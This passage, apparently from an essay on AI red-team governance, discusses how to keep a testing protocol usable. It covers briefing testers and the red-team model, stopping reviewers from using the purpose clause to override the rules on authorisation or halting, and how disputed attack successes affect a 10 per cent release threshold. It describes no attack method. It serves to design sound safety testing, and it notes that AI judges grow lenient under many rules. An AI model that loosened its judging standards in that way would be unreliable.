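A protocol with nine clauses, a file of precedents and two sets of barriers is a lot to absorb, and each addition can conflict with another part. Liao and colleagues also found that AI judges became more lenient when they had 57 rules to apply at once. But few people need the whole document. NIST suggests a one- or two-page memorandum that testers can show to staff, listing the permitted and forbidden activities and someone to contact. The red-team model needs only its limits, its resources and the criterion for success, while the precedents can go to the reviewers. The TAIRC essay recommends that a small organisation examine only one system, in one context, for one or two serious risks.

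The purpose clause is harder to control because a reviewer who describes the purpose broadly enough could use it to excuse a breach of any rule, which would leave the protocol with one vague standard. The protocol should say that reviewers may use the purpose to fill gaps, but never to override the rules on authorisation, targets or halting. An attack on a forbidden target still breaks the rule, even if reviewers keep the result as evidence about the safeguards. Reviewers should also have to identify the gap in writing before they rely on the purpose. If they rely on it more and more often, the drafter probably needs to write another rule.

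Rulings also take time, and a developer waiting to release a product will complain about delays. But halting never has to wait for a panel, and reviewers can often leave other disputes until later. Suppose a company will not release the assistant if at least 10 per cent of attacks succeed. In 400 runs, 30 attacks clearly succeed and another 20 are in dispute, so the rate is between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent. Two reviewers who each spend an hour on every dispute would need 40 hours. They can stop sooner if they accept ten of the disputed successes, which brings the rate to 10 per cent, or reject eleven, which keeps it below that. If 45 attacks had clearly succeeded, the rate would already be above 10 per cent and the company would not need any rulings to decide against release.

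If disputes that could change the decision are still open on the release date, the company should provisionally count them as successes for the red team. This gives the developer a reason to supply its evidence promptly. But the red team could then benefit from delay, so the protocol should give both sides the same deadline for evidence.
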